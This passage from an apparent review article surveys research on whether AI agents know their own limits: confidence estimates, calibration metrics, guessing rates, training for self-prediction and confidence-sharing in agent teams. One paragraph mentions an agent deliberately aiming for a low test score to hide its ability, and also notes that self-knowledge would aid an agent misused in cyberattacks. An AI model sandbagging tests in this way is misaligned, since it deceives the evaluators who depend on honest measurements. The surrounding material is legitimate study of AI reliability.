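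The researchers drew the tasks from 271 that all the original models could solve and 193 that none of them could. A sequence of nine contracts can combine solvable and unsolvable tasks in $2^9 = 512$ ways, and the researchers used all of them, so half the contracts were within each model's ability. If a model accepts a share $a_S$ of the solvable contracts and a share $a_F$ of the unsolvable ones, its expected profit per contract, in dollars, is

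$$\frac{a_S - a_F}{2}.$$

A model that judges its own ability perfectly earns 50 cents per contract. A model that accepts all contracts earns nothing on average, as does one that declines them all.

GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or choices over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half the time, and its profit rose, but its AUROC did not improve. Its stated confidence also fell much less than its acceptance rate. A model can earn more without getting better at distinguishing the tasks it can do from those it can't, just as agent B in the first section did better with a higher threshold for keeping a task.

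The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models, so general ability did not guarantee learning. On the ninth contract, every model's average estimate was still above 50%.

The models' choices were nevertheless approximately rational, given their inflated estimates. For each level of accumulated profit $w$, the researchers looked for a threshold $p_T(w)$ above which the model accepted contracts and below which it declined them. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all decisions. A rational agent whose confidence is exactly at the threshold is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

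$$p_T(w)\,u(w+1) + \bigl(1 - p_T(w)\bigr)\,u(w-1) = u(w),$$

where $u(w)$ is the value the agent places on having $w$ dollars. Setting $u(0) = 0$ and $u(1) = 1$ fixes the scale, and the equation then gives the other values one after another. For example, suppose a model that has earned nothing so far accepts contracts only when its confidence is above 75%. Then $0.75 + 0.25\,u(-1) = 0$, so $u(-1) = -3$, and losing a dollar matters three times as much as winning one.

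All the models preferred more money to less, as a rational agent should, and all were risk-averse. A model that accepts contracts only when its confidence is high may decline many more after a small fall in confidence, which explains how Sonnet 3.5 could change its choices so much. Caution can also make up for overconfidence. A model whose estimates are all 25 points too high, but which accepts contracts only above 75%, makes the same choices as a calibrated model with a threshold of 50%.

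The poor decisions therefore seem to have come more from monitoring than from control. Barkan and colleagues also take the match between estimates and choices as support for treating stated confidence as genuine. But the models wrote the estimate and the decision on a single line, estimate first, so they may have picked a decision to fit the number they had just written.

Better self-knowledge would also help an agent that someone is using to do harm. A failed step in a cyberattack can lead to detection, so an agent that can foresee failure is more dangerous. Overconfidence could expose an agent that aims for a low score on a test to hide its ability, because it would fail some questions it meant to get right and score lower than it intended.

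### During the work

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 499 tasks that involved fixing a reported problem in existing software. Each model could take up to 70 actions per task, such as running a command, and estimated its chance of success after each one.

The researchers expected the estimates to improve as the agents became familiar with the task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became substantially less overconfident, while all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose, then fell below its starting level. They quickly became confident on tasks they would solve, but slowly gained confidence on tasks they would fail too. A partner that treated rising confidence as a sign of progress would therefore be reassured on tasks where it should step in. Most of the OpenAI models did get better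 at telling successes from failures as they worked. Models that reasoned at length before acting were no better than the others, which also surprised the researchers.

Kaddour and colleagues found that agents' confidence usually fell as they worked, but their estimates became hardly more informative about whether they would succeed. Confidence fell on 71% of tasks for GPT-5.2-Codex and 97% for Claude Opus 4.5, by similar amounts whether the agent went on to succeed or fail. Opus 4.5's confidence fell slightly more on tasks it solved (46 points) than on tasks it failed (38 points). Three-quarters of the way through, Opus 4.5's mean estimate was below its success rate, so an agent that gave up whenever its confidence dropped would abandon many tasks it was about to solve. Gemini 3 Pro was a partial exception. Its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, but its estimates remained far too high.

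The two studies differed in their models, their tasks and who made the judgement. Barkan's agents rated their own progress as they worked, whereas Kaddour's estimators read a record of another agent's work, with instructions that included looking for signs of confusion. Any of these differences could explain why confidence rose in one study and fell in the other.

### After the work

In Kaddour and colleagues' study, all three models were slightly worse at telling success from failure after the attempt than before it, even though a reviewer of finished work can see both the task and the proposed solution. These AUROC values show the difference.

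| Model | Before | After | After, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

With only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% confidence interval was 0.50 to 0.75 before the attempt and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. The safer conclusion is that seeing the solution didn't clearly help.

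Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. One task was to support a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. Before the attempt, the estimator gave a 45% chance of success, because the agent might not find the exact name of the setting without an outside reference. After seeing a tidy solution, the reviewer gave 82%, but the solution failed.

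These reviewers could not run the code, which a programmer would normally do. But Barkan's agents could run commands and still ended up overconfident. Several of the Claude Sonnet models did discriminate significantly better after the researchers asked them to reflect on their submitted answers.

Kaddour and colleagues also tried telling the reviewer to look for bugs before estimating the chance of success. This lowered the mean estimates by 12 to 15 points and reduced the calibration error (ECE) of all three models, for example from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. In a task about a library catalogue, the ordinary reviewer gave a sensible-looking one-line addition an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer found that a later step would leave out the new information and gave it 25%, and the solution failed. Bug-hunting reviews cost 52 cents each on average, compared with 23 cents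 for ordinary ones.

When agents fail most of the time, anything that lowers their estimates will improve calibration, even if the reviewer has noticed nothing new. This seems to have happened with GPT-5.2-Codex, whose estimates fell by 11 points on good solutions and 12 on bad ones. A statistical correction fitted to past results would have reduced its ECE to 0.01 rather than 0.30. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates fell by 5 points on good solutions and 18 on bad ones, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell by 8 and 16. These two reviewers may have found more faults, but neither difference is significant.

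Asking several models did not make the predictions reliable, because the three models were usually wrong when they agreed. Before the attempt, all three made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right. When they looked for bugs, they agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of the shared predictions were right.

### Whose success does the estimator predict?

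Kaddour's estimator judges another agent, which runs on the same model but has different instructions and a separate memory. Barkan's first experiment is similar, since the model made the estimate in one exchange and wrote the program in another. If "self" means the model, an estimate made before the attempt is still self-knowledge, because it concerns what that model can do. If "self" means one particular run, the estimator is an outside observer, like the women who judged their own confidence from a silent video.

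After the attempt, the estimate is closer to an ordinary review, which another model could also do. In a small comparison on 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro both gave higher estimates to GPT's solutions. GPT's mean estimate was 74% for its own solutions and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini's was 72% for its own and 91% for GPT's. GPT solved more of the 100 tasks, so its higher estimates for its own solutions may partly reflect quality rather than favouritism. Gemini's AUROC was about the same for its own solutions as for GPT's (0.57 and 0.55). GPT's was higher for its own (0.55 and 0.39), but 25 tasks are too few to establish an advantage.

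A company deciding which agent should get a task can use such an estimate either way, as long as it predicts the result. The distinction matters more when the relevant information exists only within one run, such as an assumption the agent made early on and never wrote down. An estimator that shares the agent's model but not its internal state during that run has no access to this information.

### Knowing when to decline a question

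The newest models in these two studies date from around the end of 2025, and developers have since replaced them. There are more recent figures for a simpler kind of self-knowledge, namely whether a model admits that it can't answer a factual question. They come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines what it calls the hallucination rate as

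$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partial answers} + \text{questions not attempted}}.$$

Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it does not give the correct answer. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) adds 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

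The firm also calculates a net score, which rises with each right answer, falls with each wrong one and doesn't change when the model declines to answer. The payoffs are the same as in Barkan's contracts. If $a$ is the share of questions a model gets right and $h$ is its guessing rate, both as fractions, the net score is $100\,[a - h(1-a)]$. We can use this formula to estimate results per 100 questions, including those for Claude Fable 5.2, the model with the highest accuracy.

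| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Share of full answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 87% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 18 | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 92% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 96% |

Models with high accuracy can evidently still be poor at recognizing their limits. Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy but guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer. GPT-6.2 Astra has the second-highest accuracy and an even higher guessing rate than Opus 5.5.

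Declining to answer a question can help a team almost as much as knowing the answer. Suppose each model passes the questions it declines (third column) to a partner with good reference works, who answers 70% of them correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon and its partner would get about 84 questions right, compared with 85 for Fable 5.2 and its partner. Opus 5.5 knows more of the answers than Carbon, but it and its partner would get only about 78 right because it hands over too few of the questions it will get wrong.

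A low guessing rate does not by itself prove good self-knowledge, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of only 8%. But Gemini 4 Carbon cannot be declining at random, because it would then have to be able to answer about 92% of all the questions correctly, and even the most accurate model answers only 79% correctly. It must be choosing fairly well which questions to decline, though the rate does not show how many of the declined questions it could have answered.

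A high rate may reflect poor control instead of poor monitoring. When it launched the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that grading right answers without penalising wrong ones encourages models, and the companies that train them, to attempt every question. Such a model might guess even when it has some internal indication that it lacks the answer. The rate also depends on how much reasoning the user asks for. At medium effort, Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4% instead of 11%.

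### Which older findings may no longer hold

Guessing rates have changed quickly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of the first 40 models had a positive net score, led by Gemini 3 Pro with 13 points. Claude Fable 5.2 now has 67. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the guessing rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The firm changed the questions in October, so comparisons with earlier scores are approximate. On the new version, GPT-6 Astra's rate is 50%, which is lower than that of its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra.

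The gap sizes that Kaddour and colleagues measured are the results most likely to be out of date. Overconfidence shrinks when agents solve more tasks, even if they have learned nothing about themselves. An agent that still gave a mean estimate of 73% but solved 75% of the tasks would be slightly underconfident, though harder tasks could make it overconfident again.

Gemini 3 Pro's successors may also no longer share its near-certainty, since they are now among the models that most readily decline questions. This evidence is indirect, because recognising an unfamiliar fact is different from predicting whether a long series of actions will succeed. Barkan and colleagues' finding that newer models and reasoning models were not generally better at discrimination also needs retesting. A higher success rate doesn't automatically raise AUROC, but the improvement they saw within the Claude family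 may have continued. However, models still tend to attempt too much, at least on factual questions.

### Training an agent on its own results

Developers can also train an agent to predict its own success. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in text-based simulations of household tasks, adventure games and online shopping. At every step, the agent chose an action and stated its confidence $c$ that the whole attempt would succeed. After the attempt, training rewarded each statement with

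$$1 - (c - Y)^2,$$

where $Y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the true chance of success is $p$, the expected reward is $1 - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2$, which is highest when $c = p$. For an attempt with a 20% chance, an agent that states 20% expects a reward of 0.84, while one that states 90% expects only 0.35. Exaggerating in either direction therefore lowers the reward.

In the household tasks, the agent made six attempts at each training task and learned from the results. Hathidara tried four versions of the reward, each with an extra term that affected the spread of the confidence values. ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, while the agent's success rate stayed at roughly 20%. Much of this improvement came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeded, which doesn't require distinguishing one task from another. But AUROC over the first three steps also rose, from 0.69 to between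 0.74 and 0.79. Training that rewarded only the correct format for stating confidence had no clear effect.

An agent's confidence can be higher on successful attempts than on failed ones because the agent recognises easy tasks or because it notices that a particular attempt is going well. In longer attempts, confidence may also just reflect how many steps the agent has taken. Hathidara distinguished these explanations by comparing confidence across different tasks, and then between successful and failed attempts at the same task.

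On the household tasks, the agent mainly got better at recognising which tasks it would fail. Before training, it had no useful estimate at the first step. When Hathidara had it always choose its most likely response, it stated exactly 50% for each of 64 tasks. It could already rank tasks well after some feedback from the simulation, and training let it do so from the start. This helps with delegation, because the agent can hand over a task before spending time on it. But the benefit mostly disappears if a partner can wait for the first three steps. Choosing the half of the tasks with the highest early confidence gave a success rate of about 36% before training and no higher after it.

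The household agent did not become measurably better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Training did improve this ability in the adventure games, but only during the first few steps. An agent with this training might know that it usually fails at a certain kind of task, yet not notice when it is failing at one it can usually do. Hathidara suggests that teaching an agent to notice this would require training that contrasts attempts at the same task. The household experiments used one training run for each version of the reward. All the experiments used small, older models in simple simulated worlds, so larger agents might learn more from the same method.

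## Can AI agents learn their own limits by working together?

Hathidara trained an agent by scoring each of its confidence statements against the result. Agents might also learn when to be confident without such scores, if their team does better when they are honest. *Don't lie to your friends* (Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, tested this idea with a method called collaborative self-play. A small team of agents answers questions together, and training rewards only a correct final answer reached with few searches.

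### A team with different search tools

The team consists of one asker and two helpers. All three run on the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and differ only in their instructions and tools. One helper can search Wikipedia, and the other can search PubMed, a database of medical research. The asker has no search tool. A typical round has four steps:

1. The asker receives a short factual question, such as where the iron for the Eiffel Tower came from, and chooses "ask" to send it to both helpers.
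2. Each helper decides whether to choose "search", which retrieves passages from its own source.
3. Each helper sends back a reply and labels it "answer" if it is confident or "hedge" if it is guessing.
4. The asker sees the two labelled replies, but not which helper sent which, and gives the final answer.

The whole team then receives a single reward:

$$R = F_1 - \delta \times (\text{number of searches})$$

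Here $\delta$ is a small penalty for each search, and $F_1$ measures how much the words of the final answer overlap with those of the correct one. If the correct answer is "Forges de Pompey", the reply "Pompey" contains one of the three words and no wrong ones, so its $F_1$ is 0.5.

The labels affect the reward indirectly, because the asker has to choose between the helpers when they disagree. Even before training, when the asker received one "answer" and one "hedge", it passed on the "answer" 80% of the time. If a helper labels a bad guess "answer", the asker may therefore pass on that guess instead of the other helper's correct reply.

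For training, the team makes 32 attempts at each question. The researchers group the attempts by their sequence of actions and find the sequence with the highest average reward. If that average is high enough, they take the best attempt with that sequence and train the model to imitate each step. They repeat the process with the newly trained model, for three rounds in all.

Averaging rewards over a sequence prevents the model from learning from lucky guesses. Suppose a helper guesses in 10 of the 32 attempts and is right 3 times, and searches in the other 22 and is right 18 times. If each search carries a penalty of 0.05, a correct guess gets a reward of 1 and a successful search gets 0.95, so the single attempt with the highest reward is a guess. But the average reward is 0.30 for guessing and about 0.77 for searching, so the model learns to search.

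### When one helper should search and the other hedge

To find out when such a reward should lead to honest labels, Eisenstein and colleagues analysed a simpler game between the two helpers. Each player either searches and answers confidently (S) or guesses and hedges (G). Player $i$ is right with probability $\alpha_i$ after searching, and either player is right with probability $\beta$ after guessing. Player 1 has the better search tool, so $\alpha_1 > \alpha_2$. The asker follows the more confident player and chooses at random if both are equally confident. Both players earn 1 if the asker's choice is right, and each pays $\delta$ for its own search. Writing $\bar\alpha$ for the average of $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, the expected payoffs to players 1 and 2 are:

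| | Player 2 searches | Player 2 guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 searches | $\bar\alpha - \delta,\ \bar\alpha - \delta$ | $\alpha_1 - \delta,\ \alpha_1$ |
| Player 1 guesses | $\alpha_2,\ \alpha_2 - \delta$ | $\beta,\ \beta$ |

An equilibrium is a pair of choices in which neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. Leaving aside exact ties and players who choose at random, the theorem gives three cases:

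- If $\alpha_1 < \beta + \delta$, even the better tool isn't worth its cost, and the only equilibrium is for both to guess.
- If $\alpha_1 > \beta + \delta$, and either $\alpha_1 > \alpha_2 + 2\delta$ or $\alpha_2 < \beta + \delta$, the only equilibrium is for player 1 to search and player 2 to hedge.
- If $\alpha_2 > \beta + \delta$ and $\alpha_1 < \alpha_2 + 2\delta$, there are two equilibria. In each of them one player searches and the other hedges, but the searcher can be either player.

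Suppose that player 1 is right 80% of the time after searching, that a guess is right 30% of the time, and that each search subtracts 0.05 from the payoff. The table compares a player 2 whose searches succeed 40% of the time with one whose searches succeed 75% of the time.

| Choices | Payoffs if $\alpha_2 = 0.4$ | Payoffs if $\alpha_2 = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|
| Both search | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.725, 0.725 |
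| Player 1 searches, player 2 guesses | 0.75, 0.80 | 0.75, 0.80 |
| Player 1 guesses, player 2 searches | 0.40, 0.35 | 0.75, 0.70 |
| Both guess | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.30 |

With the poor tool, player 2 should hedge when player 1 searches, because a confident answer would only compete with player 1's better one. Player 1 should search whatever player 2 does, since searching raises its payoff from 0.30 to 0.75 if player 2 guesses and from 0.40 to 0.55 if player 2 searches. The only equilibrium is therefore for player 1 to search and player 2 to hedge, which is the outcome we would want.

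With the better tool, player 1 no longer has a reason to correct player 2's mistake. If player 2 is already searching, player 1 earns 0.75 by guessing and 0.725 by searching too, because a second search takes 0.05 off player 1's payoff and raises the team's accuracy by only 2.5 points. If player 1 guesses, player 2 should keep searching. The player with the worse tool may therefore end up searching, and the team is then right 75% of the time instead of 80%. The confident reply is still much better than the hedged one, but the labels no longer show which player has the better tool.

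The game penalizes each player only for its own searches, while training penalizes the team for all of them. This doesn't change the equilibria, because a player can't alter the penalty for its partner's search by changing its own action. Training compares whole sequences of actions, so it could in principle detect the difference between a team reward of 0.75 when player 1 searches and 0.70 when player 2 does. But with only 32 attempts per question, chance could easily hide such a small difference.

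Designers can avoid the problem by giving helpers tools that suit clearly different questions, as Wikipedia and PubMed do. This matters more in larger teams. With $n$ players, the theorem guarantees the right equilibrium if the best tool is worth using and beats every other by more than $n\delta$. At a search cost of 0.05, ten helpers would need a gap of more than 50 percentage points for this guarantee.

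### Testing a helper on its own

The researchers trained the team on medical questions from BioASQ and questions about lesser-known subjects from PopQA. To see whether what an agent learns in a team is still useful without a partner, they then switched off "ask" and tested each helper alone. They used new questions from BioASQ and PopQA, and questions from two sets not used in training, Natural Questions and EntityQuestions.

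They compared self-play with the original model, given only instructions and examples, and with direct supervision. In direct supervision, the model attempted questions alone and learned to choose "answer" where its reply scored above 0.5 and "hedge" otherwise. This is similar to Hathidara's training on an agent's own results. The table gives $F_1$ on a scale of 0 to 100, with the share of questions on which the agent searched in brackets.

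| Agent and training | BioASQ | PopQA | Natural Questions | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, instructions only | 42 (97%) | 34 (>99%) | 41 (98%) | 52 (>99%) |
| Wikipedia, self-play | 54 (18%) | 32 (48%) | 40 (21%) | 43 (36%) |
| Wikipedia, direct supervision | 54 (14%) | 29 (19%) | 40 (9%) | 37 (13%) |
| PubMed, instructions only | 58 (98%) | 11 (98%) | 27 (97%) | 21 (98%) |
| PubMed, self-play | 57 (23%) | 24 (19%) | 38 (10%) | 33 (13%) |
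| PubMed, direct supervision | 57 (18%) | 24 (4%) | 38 (6%) | 33 (6%) |

The untrained model searched almost every time, even when its source was unlikely to contain the answer, and irrelevant passages made its replies worse. After self-play, the PubMed agent searched on only 19% of PopQA questions and its score more than doubled. The Wikipedia agent searched much more often on PopQA than on BioASQ, so it had learned something about where its tool was useful.

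However, the Wikipedia agent sometimes searched too little. On EntityQuestions, which asks about obscure subjects that Wikipedia covers, it would have done better to search every time. Self-play lowered its score from 52 to 43, and direct supervision lowered it to 37. Self-play greatly reduced the number of searches, but whether that was worth losing nine points depends on the resources each search uses.

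Eisenstein and colleagues also examined whether the agents searched on the right questions. They ranked questions by the probability that the agent would choose "search", then allowed searches only for the top-ranked ones. The original model's ranking was barely better than random, while all the trained models' rankings were clearly better. On the two unfamiliar sets, the ranking from self-play held up better than the one from direct supervision.

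In a second test, they ranked questions by how strongly the agent preferred "answer" to "hedge" when it could not search. On the familiar question sets, direct supervision gave the best ranking, and self-play was nearly as good. Self-play's result is surprising because the two helpers have the same memory and differ only in their tools, so the game gives them little reason to learn which facts they remember. On the unfamiliar sets, self-play, direct supervision and the original model were about equally good.

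The paper presents both tests as measures of calibration, but they measure discrimination, since halving every probability would leave the rankings exactly the same.

### Why the asker must not know who is speaking

In another version of the training, the asker saw which helper had sent each reply. The asker could then learn to trust the PubMed helper on medical questions and the Wikipedia helper on most others, regardless of the labels. This made little difference to $F_1$, but the preference for "answer" over "hedge" predicted much less reliably which replies were right. On the unfamiliar question sets, this version clearly did worse than the other three.

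This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, because the researchers changed only a few words in the asker's instructions. Helpers learn to report their confidence honestly when the asker depends on it, and have less reason to do so when the asker can rely on their identities instead. So an agent with a known speciality may work well in its usual team but lack the self-knowledge it would need with a new partner. Developers may want to hide the helpers' identities during training even if they plan to reveal them later.

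The experiments covered one fairly small model and short factual questions with known answers. The helpers could express only two levels of confidence and could not rephrase a question before searching. Because all the agents were copies of one model, they were likely to mean the same thing by "answer" and "hedge". Agents built on different models might mean different things and so mislead one another, as people do when they use the confidence scale differently. Self-play still needs the correct answer to calculate the reward, but nobody has to decide what each helper should have done.

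### Adding a second network that judges confidence

A different approach is to build self-monitoring into each agent. In *Metacognitive Architecture for Perceptual and Social Systems*, a master's thesis at the University of Montreal, Vargas Mazuera (2025) added a small second network to agents that learn to play games through reinforcement learning. The main network chooses the agent's actions. The second network receives the difference between the main network's input and a reconstruction of that input, then places a high or low bet.

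In the games, a high bet is correct if the agent's latest reward $r_t$ is above a running average $A_t$ of its rewards:

$$A_t = 0.45\,r_t + 0.55\,A_{t-1}$$

If the average was 10 and the agent now earns 14, the new average is 11.8, so the second network should have bet high. Errors in the bets also adjust the main network, which might help it represent the game more usefully.

Vargas Mazuera combined this with a cascade, which lets activity in the main network build up over 50 small steps. The thesis reports tests of the two additions, separately and together, in four games from Melting Pot, DeepMind's set of multi-agent environments. The table gives the average rewards, and arrows mark significant differences from ordinary agents.

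| Game | Ordinary agents | Second network only | Cascade only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest, partnership | 29.2 | 29.0 | 27.2 ↓ | 34.5 ↑ |
| Harvest, closed | 19.5 | 19.2 | 26.1 ↑ | 25.2 ↑ |
| Chemistry | 1.18 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1.11 |
| Territory | 57.9 | 54.0 | 42.0 ↓ | 48.5 ↓ |

The second network alone made no significant difference in any game. Combining it with the cascade helped in both harvest games, but the cascade alone did just as well in one of them, and the combination hurt performance in the territory game. Only the results from the partnership game suggest that judging confidence adds something, and only together with the cascade, which more than quadrupled the training time. Each result comes from just three training runs of 300,000 steps, and Vargas Mazuera calls the multi-agent findings preliminary.

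These experiments are also a weak test of whether self-knowledge helps agents cooperate. An agent's reward may rise above its average because its partners played well, so a correct bet need not reflect any knowledge of its own ability. The agents also did not share their bets with one another, whereas in collaborative self-play a helper's confidence directly affects what its partner does.

### Rewarding confidence and messages directly

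Without special training, models gain little from talking to one another. In *MT-PingEval*, Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models play games with different private information, such as different images, and a fixed total length for their messages. In most of the games, scores stayed flat or fell as this total was split into more turns, from 2 up to 16. More turns should never hurt, because the players can always say the same things in smaller pieces. In one game, players allowed up to 16 turns often stopped early, and even Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four on average.

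Later training methods give agents more specific feedback than a reward for the team's result. In *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a first agent to pass on its answer with the probability that it was right, and a second agent used both to produce the final answer. As in Hathidara's method, training scored the stated probability against the actual result. Training also gave more weight to the second agent's decisions where the first agent's confidence had influenced them. All the agents started from Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters.

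They tested three arrangements. In a handoff, the first agent answers part of the question and the second completes it. In a fusion, the second agent combines two reports. In a review, which they used for logic and mathematics questions, the second agent checks a complete answer. The table shows accuracy in per cent, first for agents trained only to get the answer right and then for the team with trained confidence. The last two columns show that team's accuracy when the researchers hid its confidence values or replaced them with random ones.

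| Task | Single agent | Team without confidence | Team with confidence | Confidence hidden | Confidence random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handoff | 50.5 | 47.5 | 59.0 | 50.0 | 49.3 |
| Fusion | 50.5 | 54.8 | 61.5 | 55.0 | 54.8 |
| Logic review | 71.5 | 73.9 | 76.6 | 76.3 | 73.9 |
| Mathematics review | 72.8 | 72.9 | 78.7 | 77.4 | 73.1 |

In the handoff, a team that could not share confidence did worse than one agent alone, while a team that could did much better. The second agent searched more often when the first was unsure. In the reviews, hiding confidence did little harm, probably because the second agent could check the reasoning. Random confidence values did more harm than hidden ones, so misleading confidence can be worse than none.

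Training for correct answers alone left the handoff team badly overconfident. Fan and colleagues measured the team's Brier score, the average squared gap between its final confidence and the result, where lower is better. The team scored 0.45, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always stating 50%. Training its confidence lowered the score to 0.19 and raised AUROC from 0.63 to 0.82. This does not contradict the results of collaborative self-play. The overconfident team had no way to pass confidence from one agent to the next, so honest labels would not have raised its reward.

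A program calculated these probabilities from the model's internal scores for two designated symbols. When the first agent wrote its confidence as text instead, its AUROC on the logic questions was 0.50, compared with 0.75 for the calculated values. Here, too, an agent could have useful information about its own reliability but be unable to express it well.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, rewarded individual messages. In their training game, a team chooses the best of four options, each with five ratings, and each agent sees only some of the ratings. A program calculates how probable the correct option $y^*$ is given what each agent knows, $K_i$, and adds up the team's surprisal:

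$$\Phi = -\sum_i \log_2 P(y^* \mid K_i)$$

An agent earns a reward when its message lowers this total. A rating that raises the probability of the correct option from 1/4 to 1/2 for two listeners is worth two bits. Repeating a rating that everyone already has is worth nothing. The reward for a request depends on how much a truthful reply would help, which gives agents a reason to notice what they don't know.

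After this training, three small models improved on seven unfamiliar team tasks by about 3.5 to 4.5 points on average. When the same self-play rewarded only the team's final choice, they improved by about 0.2 to 1.6 points. Agents went ahead without a needed clarification in 32% of conversations, down from 36%, but they withheld useful information as often as before. The method works only where a program can calculate the value of a message, as it can with a table of ratings. An agent could earn much of the reward by stating whatever nobody has yet said, without modeling its partners' minds in detail.

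A shared reward may teach an individual agent little because it also depends on what the agent's partners do. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) found that the noise this adds to the reward grows with team size. In teams of three, a less noisy signal did not improve training, but in teams of nine, a signal based on each agent's own contribution beat the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. Researchers still disagree about whether agents need individual credit. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trains every agent on one collective reward, and notes that in the video game StarCraft, agents trained on a team reward alone have matched those trained with more elaborate methods.

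Developers can also use a record of joint work to correct agents' confidence without retraining them. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, studied pairs of agents that exchange probabilities. In their model of how a report goes wrong, an agent whose evidence supports a probability $p$ hears $q$ from its partner and reports

$$\hat p = \tfrac12 + c\,(p - \tfrac12) + \lambda\,(q - \tfrac12).$$

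Here $c$ exaggerates or weakens the agent's own view, and $\lambda$ pulls the report towards the partner's. Suppose $c = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. An agent that should say 40% after hearing 70% from its partner will report 50%, and so will one that should say 60% after hearing 30%. A correction based only on the report can't distinguish these cases, but one that also uses the partner's message can recover the right value in both.

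Shi and colleagues tested this with four OpenAI models, including GPT-5, in mazes where each agent saw half of the map. Agents that exchanged stated probabilities mostly did no better than agents that named a single move. A correction learned from 100 mazes with known solutions at least doubled the success rate after four rounds of messages.

Some of the gain came from knowledge of the mazes, where the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, a crude rule that replaced any preference for up or left with equal chances of down and right worked about as well as the learned correction. For GPT-5, the learned correction worked slightly better than this rule after several rounds, so it had probably also captured something about how the agents misreport their confidence.

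## Do teams of AI agents rely on the member who knows best?

An agent's estimate of its own reliability helps a team only if it affects who does the work or whose answer the team adopts. Developers can write a program that assigns each task by comparing the agents' estimates, or they can let the agents discuss the task and decide themselves. Recent tests suggest that teams that discuss freely often fail to use what their best member knows.

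### Delegating before the work starts

Wang and Shu (2026), in *MetaCogAgent*, describe a system in which a program moves tasks between three agents, specialised in reasoning, finding facts and coding. The agents receive tasks in rotation, whatever the subject. Before starting, an agent combines two estimates of its chance of success:

$$c = 0.6\,c_v + 0.4\,c_p$$

Here $c_v$ is the confidence that the agent states for this task, and $c_p$ is its track record, a running success rate on tasks of the same type. The system then follows these steps:

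1. If $c$ is at least 0.5, the agent does the task itself.
2. Otherwise the other two agents calculate their own $c$, and the task goes to the one with the higher value if it is at least 0.5.
3. If neither reaches 0.5, all three agents solve the task and vote, with each vote weighted by $c$.
4. The system checks the answer and moves the agent's track record a tenth of the way towards 1 after a success or towards 0 after a failure.

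In one example, the coding agent receives a request for a program that computes the expected value of a geometric distribution and checks it against the formula. The agent states 45% confidence and has a 27% success rate in mathematics, so its $c$ is 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.27, or about 0.38. The reasoning agent's $c$ is 0.72 and the fact-finding agent's is 0.21, so the reasoning agent gets the task and solves it.

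When an agent's two estimates differ by more than 0.3, the threshold rises by a fifth of the difference. For example, an agent that states 70% but has a track record of 30% has a $c$ of 0.54. This would normally be enough, but the threshold is now 0.58, so the agent seeks help.

Wang and Shu compared the system with several alternatives on 700 tasks. One was AutoGen, a framework in which agents work together by conversation.

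| Method | Accuracy (%) | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Three specialists in rotation | 61.8 | 700 |
| One general agent | 65.3 | 700 |
| Assignment by keywords | 70.2 | 700 |
| AutoGen | 73.7 | 1,456 |
| Majority vote of three agents | 77.1 | 2,100 |
| MetaCogAgent | 82.4 | 1,382 |

They also removed parts of the system one at a time. Accuracy fell to 75.6% when a fixed confidence value replaced self-assessment, and to 77.3% without delegation. It was 78.1% when agents used only their track records, and 79.2% when the track records never changed.

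There are several reasons to doubt the size of these gains. Wang and Shu built the benchmark themselves, using tasks that GPT-4 wrote and two people checked. All three specialists are GPT-4 with different instructions, so they differ much less than agents with different training would. Each result comes from a single run. The threshold, weighting and learning rate were each the best of five values tried on this benchmark, so they may suit these tasks better than other tasks.

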